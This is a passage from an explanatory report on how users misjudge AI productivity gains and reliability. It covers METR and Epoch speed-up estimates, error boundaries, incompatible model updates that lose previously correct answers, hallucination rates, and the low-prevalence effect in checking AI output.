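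METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because the people who benefit most from AI had become reluctant to work without it. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. It thinks AI was likely speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how large the speed-up was.

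Other recent estimates are higher but less direct. METR (2026) had a language model read records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI used a similar method on the work of 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex. On 8% of their days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors finished work that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built things differently.

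The 19% slowdown therefore applies to the tools of early 2025. Programmers who say AI makes them faster today are probably right, though they could be wrong about how much faster. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about the value of their work as well as their speed. Angels Den, an investment site, reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but put the gain in value at only 1.4 to 2 times. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

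Gains in speed and value can differ even when a user judges both accurately. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in two hours, when building it by hand would have taken her 16. She worked eight times as fast. But if the chart is worth only four hours of her time, she would never have built it by hand, and using AI only doubled the value of her two hours.

### Whether practice or timekeeping corrects the mistake

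In these studies, practice did little to correct people's views of their own results. Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment expected to solve 16.0 of 20 problems with ChatGPT. After working through them all, they thought they had solved 16.5, but they had solved 13.0. The programmers in the first METR trial did about 15 tasks each and changed their estimate of AI's effect by four percentage points, but an accurate estimate required a change of 43. Hümmer and colleagues found overconfidence after six months but couldn't show whether it had grown or shrunk.

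None of these studies followed the same people for years or gave them regular feedback on their results. They show that people can repeat a task without getting better at judging how well they did, but not that people never learn to.

The programmers in the METR trial recorded how long each task took, but this didn't correct their mistake either. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer. But nobody does the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who finishes in two hours with AI has to guess how long it would have taken without it.

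Comparing averages solves this only with many tasks. Suppose a programmer tosses a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, and does n tasks each way. If the standard deviation of her task times is as large as their average, the margin of error for the difference, as a share of the average time, is about

1.96 × √(2 / n)

Each programmer in the trial did roughly eight tasks of each kind. With that many, the margin of error is 98%, so a programmer could not detect a 19% slowdown in her own work. She would need about 213 tasks of each kind to bring the margin down to 19%. She would need fewer if she predicted the length of each task beforehand, as the programmers in the trial did, because she could then account for differences in difficulty.

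As AI improves, individual users may find it easier to tell whether it saves them time, because a very large speed-up would become apparent after far fewer tasks than a small one. But a time log doesn't measure whether their work is correct or what they could do alone. To find that out, they would have to do some tasks without AI and have someone else check the results.

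## What happens to learned trust when the model changes

A user who tests a chatbot carefully can learn where it goes wrong, but that knowledge goes out of date when the company replaces the model. In May 2026, OpenAI began replacing ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with GPT-5.5 Instant (Nicolas, *ChatGPT*, 2026). In September it released two more models (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*), followed by an update to both dated 7 October (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Products also gain features, such as web search, that change which mistakes users should expect.

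Outdated knowledge can make people trust a system too little as well as too much. Hoefer's *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development* cites research on people who learned early how little Siri and Alexa could do and didn't ask more of them after they improved. Hoefer also watched 18 people try a calendar that turns speech into entries. It could usually handle a long, rambling account of someone's day, but some participants spoke in short, stiff statements because of their experience with Siri or Zoom's transcripts. The computer science students were the most cautious.

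### Learning where an AI goes wrong

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced the idea of an error boundary in *Beyond Accuracy*, defining it as a function that gives, for each input, whether the AI's output is correct. To find out whether people can learn one, they built a game in which the player decides whether objects on an assembly line are defective. A simulated AI called Marvin makes a recommendation. The player can accept it, or press a button to get the right answer and earn nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16.

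The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so players couldn't judge the objects for themselves. They had to learn when to accept Marvin's advice. If a recommendation has probability p of being right, accepting it earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only when p is above 80%. If Marvin is right 80% of the time overall, a player who accepts everything earns nothing.

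Twenty-five people played each version of the game, and their choices got closer to the best possible ones over the rounds. For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to reject small red circles, then small blue ones, and realised only after another mistake that the colour didn't matter. Players did better when one rule, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when there were two rules. They generally did worse when the objects had more visible features.

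The researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Players also got feedback after every round, and a chatbot's failures don't follow a simple rule like "small circles."

### When a more accurate AI makes the team worse

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), the same group used their game to test what happens after an update. Players completed 150 rounds. At the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For some players the update was compatible, meaning that the new version made no errors where the old one had been right. For others it introduced new errors. The degree of compatibility can be written as

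compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

Compatible updates improved the team's results, but incompatible ones made them worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Players then learned when the updated Marvin made mistakes, and their performance stabilised again.

An invented example with the payoffs above shows how this can happen. A player has learned exactly which 20 of every 100 objects Marvin gets wrong, and accepts its advice on the other 80. The compatible update fixes five of the 20 errors, while the incompatible one fixes ten but adds five new errors among the 80 objects where the player accepts Marvin's advice.

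| | Marvin's accuracy | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Just after a compatible update | 85% | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |
| Just after an incompatible update | 85% | 75 | 5 | $2.20 |

Once players have learned the new boundary, they can earn $3.40 in either case. But they have to find out about the new errors to learn it, which is easy in this game and much harder with a chatbot. Users may not know that anything has changed. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) calls this problem "update opacity" and warns that people may defer to a new version just because it is the latest. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites a study in which users often kept trusting a system even when an update had reduced its performance.

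### Language models also lose right answers

Language models can lose right answers in the same way. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, gave old and new versions of small, freely downloadable models the same questions. They measured the share of the old version's right answers that the new one got wrong, which is 1 minus the compatibility defined above. The table shows their results for the update from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.

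| Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +7.5 points | 5.2% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | +1.2 points | 12.0% |
| Basic Python tasks (MBPP) | +2.8 points | 13.5% |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 points | 29.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +4.5 points | 41.5% |

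Across five model updates and six tests, accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the new versions got wrong between 2.6% and 55.2% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, while Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

The highest figures exaggerate how much knowledge users would lose. The models scored close to chance on the graduate science questions, so many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that no user could have learned to rely on. The losses on programming tasks are more worrying because the old model's confidence in an answer poorly predicted whether the new model would lose it, with AUCs between 0.44 and 0.70. A programmer therefore couldn't have protected herself just by rechecking the tasks where the old model had seemed unsure.

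All of these models are small and came out between late 2023 and April 2025, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's step-by-step reasoning. Larger chatbots may lose fewer right answers. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how updates affect trust.

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) did observe people changing models, using WildChat, the same collection of conversations in which O'Brien and colleagues looked for mistaken beliefs. Users generally settled into a few ways of wording requests within three to five sessions. But when 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their wording began to vary again, about as much as a new user's. This suggests a visible change of model can prompt people to experiment. However, these users had chosen to try GPT-4, and people who don't notice an update have no reason to experiment. Changes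 in wording also don't show whether users checked the answers more.

How fast people learn where an updated model fails probably depends on what they already know. In *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people with fluent or intermediate language skills got steadily better at understanding a translation system's errors, while those with basic skills struggled. If the same holds after an update, the people who most need a translation would take longest to notice new kinds of errors.

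Researchers could directly test how an update affects trust with a design similar to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026). Its 240 participants saw an AI's recommendation, decided whether to rely on it, learned whether it was right, and then estimated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Replacing the AI halfway through with a more or less accurate one would show how quickly these estimates adjust.

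### How error rates have changed

Factual error rates have fallen, but not with every release. In OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, 7.3% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking contained at least one major error, compared with 8.8% from GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% from GPT-5.2 Thinking, which came out in December 2025. A user who assumed that each new version was more accurate would have been wrong about GPT-5.1.

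Later figures come from different tests. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.1 Terra had cut factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7% on OpenAI's internal benchmarks. A company can make a factual test as hard as it likes, so these rates don't show that ChatGPT got worse, even though they are far higher than those for GPT-5.2.

Another test, AA-Omniscience, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know:

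hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) gives June 2026 hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. In November, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported 4.2% for a Google model that was not yet available. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The November figure comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it may not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

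Suppose two models each answer 45 of 100 hard questions correctly, one with a hallucination rate of 86% and the other with 4.2%. The first gives wrong answers to about 47 of the other 55 questions, so roughly half of its answers are wrong. The second gives about two wrong answers and declines the rest, so about 5% of its answers are wrong. Someone who had learned to doubt the first model's answers to obscure questions would be far too suspicious of the second.

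When models improve like this, rising trust can be a correct response. Suppose a user's trust rises from 70% to 85% over a year while the chatbot's accuracy rises from 75% to 93%. Their bias goes from −5 points to −8, so they now underrate the chatbot slightly more than before. If accuracy had stayed at 75%, the same rise in trust would have given them a bias of +10 points. A survey that measured only trust couldn't distinguish these cases.

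### Why rare errors are easier to miss

As errors become rarer, people tend to miss a larger share of them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it in visual search, where people look for a target in an image. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one.

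The total number of errors that get through can still fall. The figures above imply 35 missed tools per 1,000 images when half the images contain one, but only three when 1% do. Similarly, someone who uses a more accurate chatbot may catch a smaller share of its errors and still end up with fewer errors in their work. The remaining errors could still be harmful, especially if the user has given up other safeguards.

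Part of the effect is reasonable. Suppose a warning sign, such as a suspiciously exact figure, is three times as common in wrong answers as in right ones. The table shows how likely an answer with that sign is to be wrong.

| Chatbot's overall error rate | Chance that an answer with the warning sign is wrong |
|---|---|
| 20% | 43% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 3% |

In the earlier example, a five-minute check saved time if the chance of an error was above about 5%. By that rule, the user should check answers that show the warning sign with the first two chatbots, but not with the third. Letting the third chatbot's rare errors through is sensible if the user has the error rate right and the stakes are modest.

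It is less clear how strongly the low-prevalence effect applies when people check AI's work. Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command less often after approving many safe ones, and programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment found fewer hidden defects after a task with correct code. Both results fit the effect, but neither experiment varied how common errors were overall. Reading a paragraph also differs from scanning an image, because a false statement may look the same as a true one however long someone searches.

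Rare errors also slow relearning, because a user who needs 149 checks to be fairly sure of finding an error may not finish them before the company replaces the model again.

### The same trust for old and new tasks

As chatbots improve, people give them harder work, as Anthropic's engineers did. Suppose a user expects a chatbot to be right 80% of the time, which matches its accuracy on her usual tasks. A new model then raises its accuracy on those tasks to 95%, and she starts to delegate harder tasks, on which it succeeds 65% of the time. If she still expects 80% on everything, she trusts it too little on her usual tasks and too much on the harder ones.

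| | Trust | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tasks, old model | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Usual tasks, new model | 80% | 95% | −15 points |
| Harder tasks, new model | 80% | 65% | +15 points |

If she does 100 tasks of each kind, the new model's average accuracy is 80%, so her overall bias is still zero. A survey would show no change in her trust or in how well it matched average accuracy. But she probably checks her usual tasks too much and the harder ones too little. The harder tasks contain 35 of the 40 errors. If she checked 40 of the 200 answers at random, she would cover about eight errors. If she checked 40 answers from the harder tasks alone, she would cover about 14. Just knowing which kind of task is riskier would raise her AUC from 0.5 to 0.73.

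Correcting one mistake can make the other worse. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who finished one task with ten points more trust in an AI started the next with about three to four points more, even when the tasks were unrelated. If the user notices the improvement on her usual tasks and raises her trust in the model on those tasks by 15 points, her trust in it on the harder tasks might rise by about five points, to 85%. She would then be right about the usual tasks but 20 points too trusting about the harder ones.

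Users can notice a change sooner by keeping some questions the old model got right and trying them again after each update. If the new model gets 12% of such questions wrong, as Qwen3 did on short programs, a set of 20 has a 92% chance of revealing at least one new error. At 2.6%, the chance is only 41%. But these questions don't measure how well the model does on tasks users have only just begun to delegate, so users have to start checking those from the beginning again.
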